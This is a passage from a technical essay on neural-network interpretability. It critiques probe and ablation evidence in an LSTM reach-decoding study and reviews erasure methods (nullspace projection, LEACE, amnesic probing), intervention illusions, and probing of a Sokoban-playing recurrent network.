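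Their visualisation method, MM-PHATE, treats each unit at each time step and epoch as a point. It links each point to units with similar activity at the same step and to the same unit at other steps and epochs, then plots the points in two or three dimensions with closely linked ones near each other.

In these drawings, they measured how widely the 20 units spread out at each step, which they call intra-step entropy. Over training, this spread developed differently at early and late steps, and the 2024 version did not settle what the difference meant. The revised version divides the steps into an early and a late segment at step 350, where the trends diverge, and compares the segments using three measurements that involve the labels.

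### Probes, masks and mutual information

At selected epochs, Xie and colleagues fitted a softmax probe to the hidden states at each time step of the training recordings, then measured its accuracy on both the training and test recordings. Test accuracy for late time steps rose steadily over training and then levelled off. For early time steps, it peaked around epochs 50 to 60 and then declined, while the gap between training and test accuracy grew.

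The ablation replaced part of each saved network's input with zeros. The early-only mask kept steps 1 to 350, and the late-only mask kept steps 351 to 600. Early-only accuracy rose at first but did not keep up with the intact network's. Late-only accuracy climbed gradually through training and also stayed below the intact network's.

They also estimated the mutual information between the direction and each unit at each step, then averaged over the units. This average increased with training and was higher at later steps.

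In their interpretation, the network first exploits shortcuts in the early steps, then relies more on later steps until it integrates the whole sequence. This claim is about what information the network uses, so showing that a probe can read the information isn't enough to support it.

### Later states have read more

A late state has more input behind it than an early one, so a probe should read it better even if every step is equally informative. Suppose there are only two directions, $c = +1$ and $c = -1$, and each step brings the evidence $e_t = 0.05\,c$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A network with a single unit adds up the evidence,

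$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + e_t,$$

and answers with the sign of its final state. A probe on this state has the following accuracy, in per cent:

| Memory | Step 100 | Step 350 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 99% at each step ($\lambda = 0.99$) | 68 | 75 | 76 |
| Keeps everything ($\lambda = 1$) | 69 | 83 | 89 |

If training lengthens the network's memory, moving it from the first row to the second, the probe score rises by 13 points at the last state and by only one at step 100. The late states improve because they retain more of the early inputs, but on a heat map of probe scores the change would look like a shift towards later steps.

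The network with perfect memory also reproduces the masking result. It is 89% accurate with the whole sequence, 83% with only the first 350 steps and 79% with only the last 250. Accuracy is lower with either segment alone, even though the network has no shortcuts and only performs addition.

In the real recordings, the evidence probably arrives less evenly. *UniBCI* (2026) describes responses in this brain area as strongly driven by external perturbations, so the informative steps may cluster around when the handle pushes the arm or the arm starts to move. The timing of these events may vary between recordings. According to *Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (2021), the dataset has equal numbers of active and passive trials, but Xie and colleagues do not state which kinds their 193 recordings include.

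An experimenter could separate the effect of the amount of input from that of its position in the sequence by restarting the network at step 351 and comparing its state at step 600 with the ordinary state at step 250. Both states would reflect 250 steps of input. A probe on running totals of the 65 inputs would also show how much of the rise in readability comes from accumulation alone. The finding that late states were more readable on new recordings holds without either control, but it is not evidence that the network relied on late inputs.

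### The decline of the early states

The accumulator does not explain why early states became less readable after epoch 60. The states up to step 350 can't depend on later inputs, so the way the network processed the early inputs must have changed.

The network may not have lost the direction, though. The same 115 recordings trained both the network and the probes. Once the network overfits, details peculiar to those recordings may separate its states, and a probe fitted to those states will learn to use these details. The probe will then do badly on new recordings even if the network's states for them still encode the direction linearly. The growing gap between training and test accuracy fits this explanation.

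Fitting the probes to recordings that the network never trained on would settle the question. Only 78 are available, so the experimenter would have to fit each probe to most of them, test it on the rest, and repeat this with different splits. If early readability still fell after epoch 60, that would show the early states really had become worse. Probing the memory cell would also be useful, since Xie and colleagues probed only the hidden state.

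The word "shortcut" does not fit the early peak well, because it usually means a regularity that works on the training data but fails on new data. Probes on the early states performed best on test recordings at epochs 50 to 60, so the information in those states did generalize. Xie and colleagues may mean only that early evidence is easier to learn from, which is possible, but then ordinary overfitting explains the later decline without a change of strategy.

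### The boundary at step 350

Xie and colleagues chose the boundary using entropy trends in the same network they then probed. The entropy calculation doesn't use the labels, so this doesn't inflate the probe scores directly. But nearly any boundary would have produced a difference between the early and late segments. Suppose readability rises in a straight line from 20% at the start to 60% at step 600. The late segment's average is then 20 points higher than the early segment's wherever the boundary is, because the midpoints of the two segments are always 300 steps apart.

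The choice of boundary affects the masks but not the heat maps of probe accuracy, so this objection doesn't undermine the conclusions about early and late states. The masks also keep unequal amounts of input, 350 steps versus 250, so early-only and late-only accuracy are hard to compare directly. Repeating the masking with the boundary at every fiftieth step in turn would show whether anything changes near step 350.

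Xie and colleagues cite the agreement between entropy, probes, ablations and mutual information as support for their method. All four were measured on the same network, so an accident of its training could affect them all. Xie and colleagues also trained a GRU, a plain recurrent network and LSTMs of 10 to 50 units on these recordings, and repeated the visual analysis on those networks. Choosing a boundary on one of these networks and testing it on the others would be a much better check.

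### What the readout receives

Under the early-only mask, the network receives its last real input at step 350 and then zeros for 250 steps. If it classifies the reach from its final state alone, an error could mean either that it never used the early inputs or that it stored the direction and then lost it during the blank steps.

Whether this applies depends on which states the readout receives, which Xie and colleagues leave unclear. They place a "Flatten" layer, which joins several vectors into one long one, between the LSTM and the readout. Flattening a single state of 20 numbers would change nothing, and they mention no such layer in their other network, which they trained on motion data from smartphones. So the readout probably receives all 600 states and scores each direction by summing a contribution from every state, like the classifier that Barberan and colleagues built. It would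 then have 96,008 weights, compared with 168 if it received only the last state.

If the readout receives only the last state, probes on the masked run can show whether the network forgot the reach direction or failed to use it correctly. If the experimenter refits the probe at each step and it can decode the direction at step 350 but not at step 600, that would indicate forgetting. If the direction can still be decoded at step 600 and the network answers wrongly, the information survived in a form that the readout doesn't use correctly.

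If the readout receives every state, the first 350 states under the early-only mask match those of the intact run, so forgetting is no longer the main concern. The loss comes from the last 250 states, which lack their inputs and may also push the answer towards a wrong direction. Under the late-only mask, the first 350 states are the same for every recording, so they add the same constants to the eight scores, which could tip many answers towards one direction.

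An experimenter could avoid both effects by leaving the inputs unchanged and replacing the early terms of the sum with their averages over recordings. This removes the information the readout gets directly from the early states, but leaves the late states intact, including any early information the network has carried into them. Comparing the result with that of input masking would show which of the two routes matters.

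### Silence as an input

A copy of the raw spike counts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, consists mostly of zeros. Zero is therefore an ordinary value, and it means that the neuron did not fire at that step. The network's inputs must have been smoothed or rescaled, because each neuron's largest value in the training set is between 0.003 and 0.12, too small to be a raw count. Zero still means no activity in these inputs.

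A long run of zeros is very unusual in the input. Average inputs range from 0.0001 to 0.03 across neurons. If these are spikes per step and a typical neuron averages 0.01, the 65 neurons together produce about 0.65 spikes per step. The probability that a single step is silent is then about one half, but if spikes are independent, the probability of 250 silent steps in a row is below 1 in $10^{70}$. The masks therefore expose the network to a condition that was absent from training, even though zeros themselves were common inputs.

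Silence may even bias the network towards one answer. If some neurons fire less during reaches to the left, their silence favours "left". This is easy to check by counting how often a masked network gives each of the eight answers. Such a bias could also raise the score, because Xie and colleagues balanced the directions in the training set and moved the surplus recordings to the test set. The test set is therefore uneven, and a network that always gave one of its more common answers would be right more than one time in eight.

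Filling the masked steps with the average input for each step, instead of zeros, would keep activity at a normal level. If accuracy fell as far with averages as with zeros, missing information would be the better explanation for the drop, although averages are smoother than any real recording.

### Curves from the training recordings

The ablation curves in the appendix show accuracy on training recordings, which the network may have partly memorised. A network that recognises a recording from details spread over all 600 steps will fail when either segment is missing, even if the direction can be determined from each segment alone.

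In another experiment, Xie and colleagues shuffled the labels of some of the classes and trained LSTMs with 100 units on the result. Most runs reached a training loss near zero within 200 epochs. These networks were larger than the one with 20 units, but they show that a recurrent network can fit these recordings without learning a rule that applies to new ones.

The claim that the network integrates the whole sequence "for robust generalization" therefore needs the corresponding curves for test recordings. The networks with shuffled labels would also be a useful comparison. If their reliance also appeared to shift from early to late steps, the shift could hardly be explained by the network replacing shortcuts with better evidence about the reach.

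Even so, on the training recordings, setting either segment to zero caused the trained network to misclassify some reaches that it would otherwise have classified correctly. The network's answers therefore depend on each segment for at least some inputs, but this does not establish that both segments supplied information about the direction.

### Averaging over single units

Xie and colleagues' mutual-information estimate is an average over units, so it doesn't measure the total label information in the state, although they describe it that way. Identifying one of eight equally common directions takes 3 bits. If one of 20 units identifies the direction exactly and the other 19 are unrelated to it, the average is 0.15 bits, whereas if all 20 identify it, the average is 3 bits. The whole state contains 3 bits in both cases, so a rising average may only mean that more units carry the same information.

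The average can also miss information altogether, for instance if the direction depends on the product of two units' activities. The units of this network also differed a great deal. Xie and colleagues split them into two groups by how much each unit's activity varied over time, and a network made from the eight units in one group classified reaches much better than one made from the twelve in the other.

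Estimating the information in all 20 units jointly is hard with 115 recordings. It is more practical to estimate the linearly usable information in the whole state, using a probe's log loss on recordings that neither the probe nor the network was trained on. Until someone makes that estimate, the published average supports only the claim that single units tended to be more informative about the training labels at later steps.

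### Joining halves of different recordings

Reliance may move later, and one experiment would test this fairly directly. The experimenter joins the first 350 steps of a reach in one direction to the last 250 steps of a reach in another, and records which of the two directions the network reports. All the inputs are real, with no blank steps, and the reported direction shows which segment determined the answer. The join itself may disturb the network, so the experimenter also needs sequences made from two different reaches in the same direction. If accuracy is normal on those, the disturbance is harmless.

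Repeating this on test recordings at each saved epoch would distinguish the two explanations of the probe results. The share of answers that follow the early half should fall over training if reliance moves from early to late steps, and rise if the network's memory merely grows longer. In the example with one unit and two directions, 28% of answers follow the early half when the memory keeps 99% at each step, compared with 58% when it keeps everything.

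## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

In the study of reaches, neither the probes nor the masks showed that the network used the direction the probes could read. Testing this requires removing that variable from the network's state without changing the rest of the state, and the usual method often fails to remove it.

### Readable variables that the answer does not reflect

Basque nouns carry a suffix that marks their grammatical role (case) and number, and the verb agrees in number with up to three of them. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018) removed these suffixes and trained a bidirectional LSTM to restore them. Probes recovered the case 93.5% of the time and the number 95.0% when the network chose the right suffix. When it chose a wrong one, new probes still recovered the right case 69.7% of the time and the right number 74.7%.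 Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the state largely holds the information for the right answer even when the network gives a wrong one.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Some suffixes differ only in number, so a network can choose the wrong suffix and still have the case right. The new probes also learned only from wrongly answered words. If the network tended to confuse two cases, such a probe could learn to swap them back. There is no baseline for those words either, and on the correctly answered ones, always guessing the most common case was already right 61.7% of the time. (These probes had two hidden layers. A linear probe in the same study, which predicted whether a word belonged with the nearest verb, did clearly worse where the network was wrong: 56.2% against 70.2% in sentences with the verb "is".)

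In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned copies of a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters on eleven tasks with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors if it contained Bob. The researchers then fitted linear probes to easy questions with Alice and tested whether they could predict the true answers to hard questions with Bob. The logistic probes reached an average area under the curve of 0.76, compared with 0.69 for probes on a Transformer of similar size.

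The scores behind that average vary widely by task, as Paulo and colleagues show in the extended version. On addition, Mamba's own answers scored 0.31 against the truth and the probe scored 0.72, so the state held a better answer than the model gave. On subtraction the figures were 0.21 and 0.56, and on squaring the probe was at chance. Even on addition, the model may still use the true answer, since a model that makes systematic errors could work out the right answer first and then alter it.

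The clearest cases are those in which a variable has no role in the task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained LSTMs to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. They did the same with subjects and objects that were always singular. Probes on ordinary sentences still recovered tense, subject number and object number with 72% to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Probes were about as accurate on networks trained on the same number of unrestricted pairs.

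Much of this came from the word vectors, which had been shaped by earlier training on other text. With word vectors learned from scratch, accuracy fell to between 62% and 71%. Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the network had to say whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings, and a probe could still tell from the state whether a string contained it, though less well in smaller networks. Their probes had a hidden layer, so these results don't measure how well a linear probe could read the information. The information probably persists for the same reason as in untrained networks: a recurrent state carries its inputs forward, and training does not remove information that doesn't hurt performance.

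### Deleting the probe's direction

The common test for use starts from the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1 and written $w$. At a chosen layer or time step, the experimenter replaces the state with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\, w$$

and lets the network continue. This sets the state's component along $w$ to zero and changes nothing perpendicular to it. The old probe now gives the same output for every state. If the network's accuracy falls, people conclude that it needed the variable, and if accuracy holds, that it did not.

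Both conclusions depend on the variable being gone from the state. The refit check tests this by training a new probe on the altered states. Jiang gives the example of a state that holds a two-valued variable twice, $h = (y, y)$, and a probe that uses only the first coordinate. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one reads $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. The network's accuracy falls to chance if its readout uses the first coordinate and doesn't change if it uses the second. The variable is still in the state in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

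Deletion can fail, as the example shows, but it does not have to. A probe with a penalty on large weights would divide its weight equally between the two coordinates, and deleting the probe's direction would leave $(0, 0)$. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often deletion fails in trained networks.

### Refitting the probe

*Refit the Probe*, a preprint from June 2026, reports such an experiment. Jiang trained LSTMs, GRUs, Mamba, Mamba-2 and Transformers, each with four layers and 128 channels, on running parity, bracket depth and a permutation task. In the permutation task, each symbol either swaps the first two of three objects or rotates all three, and the network must output which of the six possible orders results. Unlike parity, this task depends on the order of the symbols. Jiang did four training runs for each combination of task and architecture, which produced 60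 networks.

Jiang deleted the probe's direction from the residual stream after a chosen layer, then fitted a new probe. The new probe's accuracy was 0.988 for Mamba on parity, compared with 0.987 for the original, and both probes scored 1.000 for the Transformer on brackets. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Both exceptions were Mamba networks on parity, and only one differed substantially, so the abstract's claim of full recovery in every case is slightly too strong. A probe for a variable with $K$ values has $K - 1$ independent directions, and a new probe could still recover the variable after Jiang deleted all of them.

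The effect on the network's own accuracy varied a great deal. Deleting one direction reduced the Transformer's accuracy on brackets by close to a third. On parity and permutations, the main text gives losses of 0 to 4.9%, which would normally be evidence that the networks did not need the variable. But an appendix gives losses on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the Transformer, and the preprint does not reconcile the two sets of figures. The refit result does not depend on which set is right.

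Rescaling can make a deletion even less informative. Jiang fitted the probes to coordinates rescaled to unit variance. To find the direction in the original state, one divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, which gives more weight to coordinates that hardly vary. For example, if the state is $(y,\; 0.01y)$, the two coordinates are equal after rescaling, and a penalised probe weights them equally. Their weights in the original state are then in the ratio 1 to 100, and deleting that direction leaves the first coordinate at 99.98% of its value. Jiang found a case like this in Mamba-130M, a language model fine-tuned on parity. The states varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and deleting it lowered accuracy by 0.02%.

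### Two erasure algorithms

Erasure aims to change the states so that no linear probe can recover the variable. Iterative nullspace projection, the method of *Null It Out* (2020), repeats the deletion until this is true. The experimenter fits a probe, deletes its direction from all the states, fits a new probe to what is left, deletes that direction too, and stops when a new probe does no better than guessing. For a two-valued variable and $m$ rounds, the result is a single matrix,

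$$h' = P h, \qquad P = (I - w_m w_m^\top) \cdots (I - w_2 w_2^\top)(I - w_1 w_1^\top),$$

where each $w_i$ has length 1. With more values, each round deletes several directions.

The method can remove far more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of the method with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' means, using each to remove gender information from word vectors. The single projection removed that information about as well and changed the rest of the space less.

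*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that needs no repetition. A linear probe trained with a standard convex loss can do no better than a constant guess if every coordinate of the state has zero covariance with the variable. The smallest change that achieves this, among linear maps with a constant added, is

$$h' = h - \Sigma^{1/2}\, P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}\,(h - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean state, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the states, and $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ rescales the states to have equal variance in every direction in which they vary. $P$ projects onto the directions that covary with the variable after this rescaling. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, a two-valued variable has at most one such direction.

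In that case the formula simplifies. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the mean states of the two groups, and $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which is the weight vector of the unpenalised regression probe up to scale (assuming that $\Sigma$ has an inverse). Then

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\; \delta.$$

The usual deletion measures the state with the probe's weights $w$ and subtracts along $w$. LEACE measures with $w$ but subtracts along $\delta$, the difference between the two groups' means, so the groups end up with the same mean. After the usual deletion, the means still differ by $\delta - (\delta \cdot w)\,w$ (with $w$ at length 1), which is zero only if $w$ points along $\delta$. It often doesn't, because a probe also uses coordinates that help it cancel noise.

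A state with two independent random signs, $y$ and $n$, shows the consequences. Let the state be $(y + n,\; n)$, and let the network's task be to report $n$, which it reads from the second coordinate. The variable $y$ plays no part in the answer. The probe for $y$ subtracts the second coordinate from the first. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

| Operation | State afterwards | New probe for $y$ | Network's answer |
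|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(y + n,\; n)$ | 100 | 100 |
| Delete the probe's direction | $(n + y/2,\; n + y/2)$ | 75 | 100 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | $(0,\; 0)$ | 50 | 50 |
| LEACE | $(n,\; n)$ | 50 | 100 |

After one round of nullspace projection, a probe can still partly read $y$. A second round removes $y$ but also removes $n$, so the network fails and seems to have needed $y$. Here, only LEACE correctly shows that the network does not need $y$.

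If the experimenter knows the label of every state, an even smaller change is enough. The experimenter regresses the states on their labels, subtracts the prediction from each state, and adds back the overall mean. With one indicator variable per label value, the prediction for each state is the average of all states with the same label. Dräger subtracted these averages to remove the emitted symbol from the copying networks' states.

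The guarantee covers the probe's loss, not its accuracy. Suppose the state is a single number. For one group, it is 1 with probability 3/4 and −3 otherwise, and for the other group the signs are reversed. Both groups average zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but the sign of the state still identifies the group 75% of the time. A network's readout could use that sign even though a new logistic probe would learn only a constant guess.

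### Amnesic probing

Erasure becomes a test of use when the network continues from the erased states. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used nullspace projection in this way on BERT, a 2018 Transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. They erased a grammatical property from the final layer's vectors and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the setting where BERT also receives the word itself as input, the accuracies in per cent were:

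| Property | Directions deleted | Probe | Words, intact | Words, property erased | Words, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Beginning of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could identify where phrases begin with accuracy well above the 59.3% expected from always guessing the more common label, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Erasing part-of-speech information did. The results don't show whether BERT uses dependency labels, because erasing them removed 738 of its 768 directions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy was unrelated to how much erasure hurt performance, though six is a small sample.

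Elazar and colleagues added a control to check whether erasing a property also removed other information. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop. Accuracy did recover for part of speech, but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so erasing dependency labels had removed other information as well.

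They also state, too strongly, that a model can't use information on which a probe scores at chance. The small GRUs of Csordás and colleagues repeated whole sequences from states that linear probes could not decode. Similarly, if linearly erasing a variable has no effect, the network may still use that variable in a nonlinear form.

### Erasing parity, permutations and depth

Jiang applied nullspace projection to the four-layer networks at the first layer where the variable became readable, removing up to 100 of the 128 directions. The drop in this table is the share of its advantage over chance that the network lost, so a drop of 1 means the network was reduced to guessing. Chance for a probe is 0.5 on parity and 0.17 on permutations.

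| Task | Network | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy left | Drop | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.000 |
| | GRU | 100 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.024 |
| | Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.000 |
| | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.000 |
| | Transformer | 96 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Permutations | LSTM | 100 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.000 |
| | GRU | 100 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.028 |
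| | Mamba | 97 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.010 |
| | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.021 |
| | Transformer | 96 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.039 |

In nine of the ten rows, the drop is between 0.78 and 0.98, while deleting random subspaces of the same size causes a drop of at most 0.039. Representations that had seemed unused when Jiang deleted one direction now seemed necessary for most of the task. Jiang concludes that the method, not the networks, caused the earlier near-zero effects.

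That conclusion about the method holds, but the large drops are less informative about the networks. In the LSTMs, a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy after the erasure. By the standard of the refit check, this is another $(y, y)$ case, in which the erasure removed the directions the network's readout used but left the variable available to another linear readout. Of the nine combinations with large drops, only the two with Mamba-2 reached chance in every run before the limit.

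The choice of layer also affects what erasure can show. For parity and permutations, Jiang erased the variable after the last layer because it usually became readable only there. The variable is the answer the network was trained to give, and in a network of this kind, normally only a normalisation step and a linear output layer follow. If no linear probe can recover the answer at that point, a linear output layer should fail as well. A large drop in performance after complete erasure is therefore close to guaranteed, and shows little about how the network arrived at its answer.

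In one Mamba run on parity, erasure removed 23 directions and left a new probe at 51.4% accuracy, yet the network lost no accuracy. Jiang reports it as the only run in which a completed erasure had no effect, and doesn't explain it. If the output layer is linear, then either the normalisation step made parity available to it, or the new probe missed a linear signal that the output layer used. The run is therefore not good evidence that a network can solve parity without representing it linearly.

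For brackets, the comparison is more informative at 32 directions, because nullspace projection reached its 100-direction limit in every combination, and deleting 100 random directions also caused drops of 0.31 to 0.64. At 32 directions, the drop is 0.83 for the Transformer and 0.56 and 0.67 for the two Mamba versions, with random drops below 0.04. For the LSTM and GRU, the drops are 0.57 and 0.73, but the random drops are 0.28 and 0.14, so the evidence is weaker for these two networks. Closed-form erasure would be a natural next step because it needs only one direction for parity and at most ten for the eleven possible depths, so it would be much less likely to remove unrelated information.

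Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models with 768 channels on parity. Deleting up to 256 directions removed 0.89 of Mamba-130M's advantage over chance and 0.71 of that of Pythia-160M, a Transformer, while random deletions removed 0.013 and 0.024. Deleting one direction had caused a loss of only 0.02% in the same kind of model as Mamba-130M. However, only 4 of the 16 runs on parity and brackets reached chance, so these results also describe partial erasure.

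### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

One might expect the layer where a probe does best to be the one where deleting its direction does most harm. On the bracket task, Jiang found otherwise in all three pretrained models:

| Model | Most readable layer | Loss from deletion there | Most fragile layer | Loss from deletion there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |
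| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |

Layers are numbered from 0. The losses vary widely between runs. The separation did not appear on the other tasks. On parity and permutations, the probe worked best on Pythia-160M at the same layer where deleting its direction did the most harm. Mamba-130M had no layer where deleting the probe's direction did clearly more harm than deleting a random one.

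These single deletions measure how much a layer's computation depends on one direction, not whether the model needs the variable. On parity, replacing the whole vector at the answer position in Mamba's second-to-last layer with one from another sequence moved the answer's score 97.5% of the way to its value in that sequence. The vector clearly determined the answer, even though deleting the probe's direction near the end of the model had almost no effect.

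When probes read several layers equally well, choosing the "best" layer can produce a spurious result. In the four-layer Mamba networks on brackets, probes were perfect at more than one layer, and small differences between runs made layer 2 the choice in two runs and layer 3 the choice in the other two. Deletion reduced performance by 12% to 14% at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3. Averaging these figures would make a difference between layers look like variation between networks.

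### When the variable comes back

In a recurrent network, erasing a variable at one time step doesn't prevent the network from restoring it at the next. Consider a network whose state is $(y, y)$, whose update copies the second coordinate into the first, and whose readout uses the first coordinate after step 5. Deleting the first coordinate at step 3 changes the state to $(0, y)$, but step 4 restores $(y, y)$, so the answer is still correct. The same deletion at step 5 reduces accuracy to chance. The network uses $y$ in both cases, but only the deletion at step 3 is followed by an update that rebuilds the first coordinate before the readout.

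Refitting the probe at step 3 would detect this, because the new probe can decode $y$ from the second coordinate. It would miss a variable that returns from outside the probed vector, such as from an LSTM's memory cell, so erasure has to cover the full state, as state replacement does.

Linear erasure may not be enough to remove a variable if the state also holds it in a nonlinear form. Suppose the state is $(ab,\; a,\; b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent random signs, and every update recomputes the product and stores it in the first coordinate. Neither $a$ nor $b$ alone covaries with the product, so linear erasure deletes only the first coordinate, and no linear probe can read the product from $(0, a, b)$. The next update restores the product, so the experimenter should refit probes at later steps as well as at the erasure step.

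The closest measurements come from layers instead of time steps. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information after one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers were 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. After erasure in the second half of the model, they were 17 to 46 points less accurate. BERT is not recurrent, but its later layers rebuilt much of this information from what the early erasures had left.

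Jiang's experiments don't test whether a recurrent network uses what the probe reads. The erasure changed the residual stream after a layer but not that layer's recurrent state, so the resulting drops don't show whether the network needs the variable in the state it carries forward.

Erasing at every step from some point on keeps the erased information from returning, but each step needs an eraser that suits it. In the two-unit memory network, which needs the cue, an eraser fitted at step 2 alone removes the second coordinate, and accuracy falls to chance. An eraser fitted to the pooled states from steps 1 to 4 changes nothing, because those states do not covary with the cue. A pooled refit check doesn't reveal the failure, since the new probe is at chance. The network still answers correctly, which could be mistaken for evidence that it doesn't need the cue.

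### Interventions that work by another route

Changing the state can also produce a misleading effect. Jiang contrasts the failure of direction removal with a result by Makelov and colleagues (2024). As Jiang summarises it, intervening on a subspace can change the output as though a feature had changed, when the effect passes through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.

A state with three coordinates shows how this can happen. Let the state be $(y, y, 0)$, where $y$ is +1 or −1, and let the readout take the sign of the second coordinate plus twice the third. The readout does not use the first coordinate, and the third is zero before the intervention, so the answer normally depends only on the second. Now take the direction $w = (1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and replace the state's component along $w$ with the one from a sequence that has the opposite $y$. The new state is $(0,\; y,\; -y)$.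 The second coordinate plus twice the third is now $y - 2y = -y$, so the answer flips.

The intervention makes $w$ appear to carry the variable that the network uses, even though it never changed the second coordinate. It took the difference between the two sequences from the first coordinate, which the readout ignores, and wrote it into the third, which the network normally leaves empty. Deletion can mislead in the same way. Removing the component along $w$ gives $(y/2,\; y,\; -y/2)$, which makes the readout's sum zero and reduces accuracy to chance.

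An ordinary penalised probe would not choose this direction, because the third coordinate never varies and so gets no weight. The danger is greater when the experimenter searches for directions that change the output, since $w$ is one of them. Exchanging the coordinates one at a time exposes the problem here. Exchanging only the second flips the answer, while exchanging only the first has no effect, and neither does exchanging only the third, which is zero in every sequence. It also helps to check whether the altered state resembles any that the network produces without intervention.

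Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the broader conclusion in a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues. They argued that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would find reasonable, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the experiments trained and evaluated the interventions. A direction can combine an ignored coordinate with an influential one and still carry a variable that the network uses. The explanation in the three-coordinate example is wrong because the influential coordinate never varies in normal operation.

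## Networks that take several internal steps before answering

After step 1, the two-unit memory network receives no new input and only updates its state. Some networks take such internal steps by design. A game-playing network can use them to compute a move, and a language model can use them for arithmetic that doesn't appear in its output.

If $i$ is the input and $F$ the update, such a network computes

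$$s_n = F(s_{n-1}, i), \qquad n = 1, \dots, N,$$

and answers from $s_N$. Input masking is of little use here, because every internal step receives the same input, and masking it at one step leaves it available at the others. The experimenter can instead skip a step, repeat one, stop early or overwrite the state.

Skipping an internal step can't show what that step did, because every step applies the same function. Skipping step 2, skipping step 7 and stopping one step early all leave $N-1$ applications of it, so all three give the same answer. To study a particular step, the experimenter has to overwrite the state there, but a network that receives its input again at every step can restore the overwritten information. Suppose the input $i$ is +1 or −1, the state starts at zero, the update is $s_n = (s_{n-1} + i)/2$, and the answer is the sign of $s_N$. Replacing $s_N$ with the final state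 for the opposite input reverses the answer. Making the same replacement one step earlier, at $s_{N-1}$, leaves the answer unchanged, because the last update gives the state the correct sign again.

Probe scores are easier to interpret when the network receives the same input at every internal step. In the study of reaches, later states had received more input than earlier ones, which could by itself raise the score. With internal steps, all the states depend on the same input, so a rising score reflects how the updates transformed it.

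### A recurrent network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a recurrent network for such games. It learns by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure, and it solves more levels if the experimenter makes the player stand still for a few moves at the start. This behaviour suggests planning, but doesn't show whether the network plans internally.

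*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines one of these networks. It has three LSTM layers, each with its state arranged as an 8 × 8 grid that matches the board, with 32 memory-cell numbers per square. Each square's update uses the neighbouring squares and a summary of the whole board. For every move, the network encodes the board once and then runs the three layers three times, so a move takes three internal steps. Every layer receives the encoding at each step, and the state carries over to the next move. After training on 250 million moves, the network solved 97.3% of new levels.

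For every square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the next box will leave it. Either variable can also be "never". The labels describe the network's future behaviour, so the experimenter has to let it finish the level to obtain them. A one-square probe reads the 32 cell numbers at that square and has only 160 weights. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the raw board, which has seven numbers per square.

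Most squares have the label "never", which makes plain accuracy misleading. They used the macro F1 score instead. The F1 score of one label is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are right and $R$ the share of its true cases that the probe finds. Macro F1 is the average over the five labels. A probe that always predicts "never" scores just under 0.2. Averaging the scores published for each label gives:

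| Variable | Probe reads | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's direction | 1 square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Player's direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box direction | 1 square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

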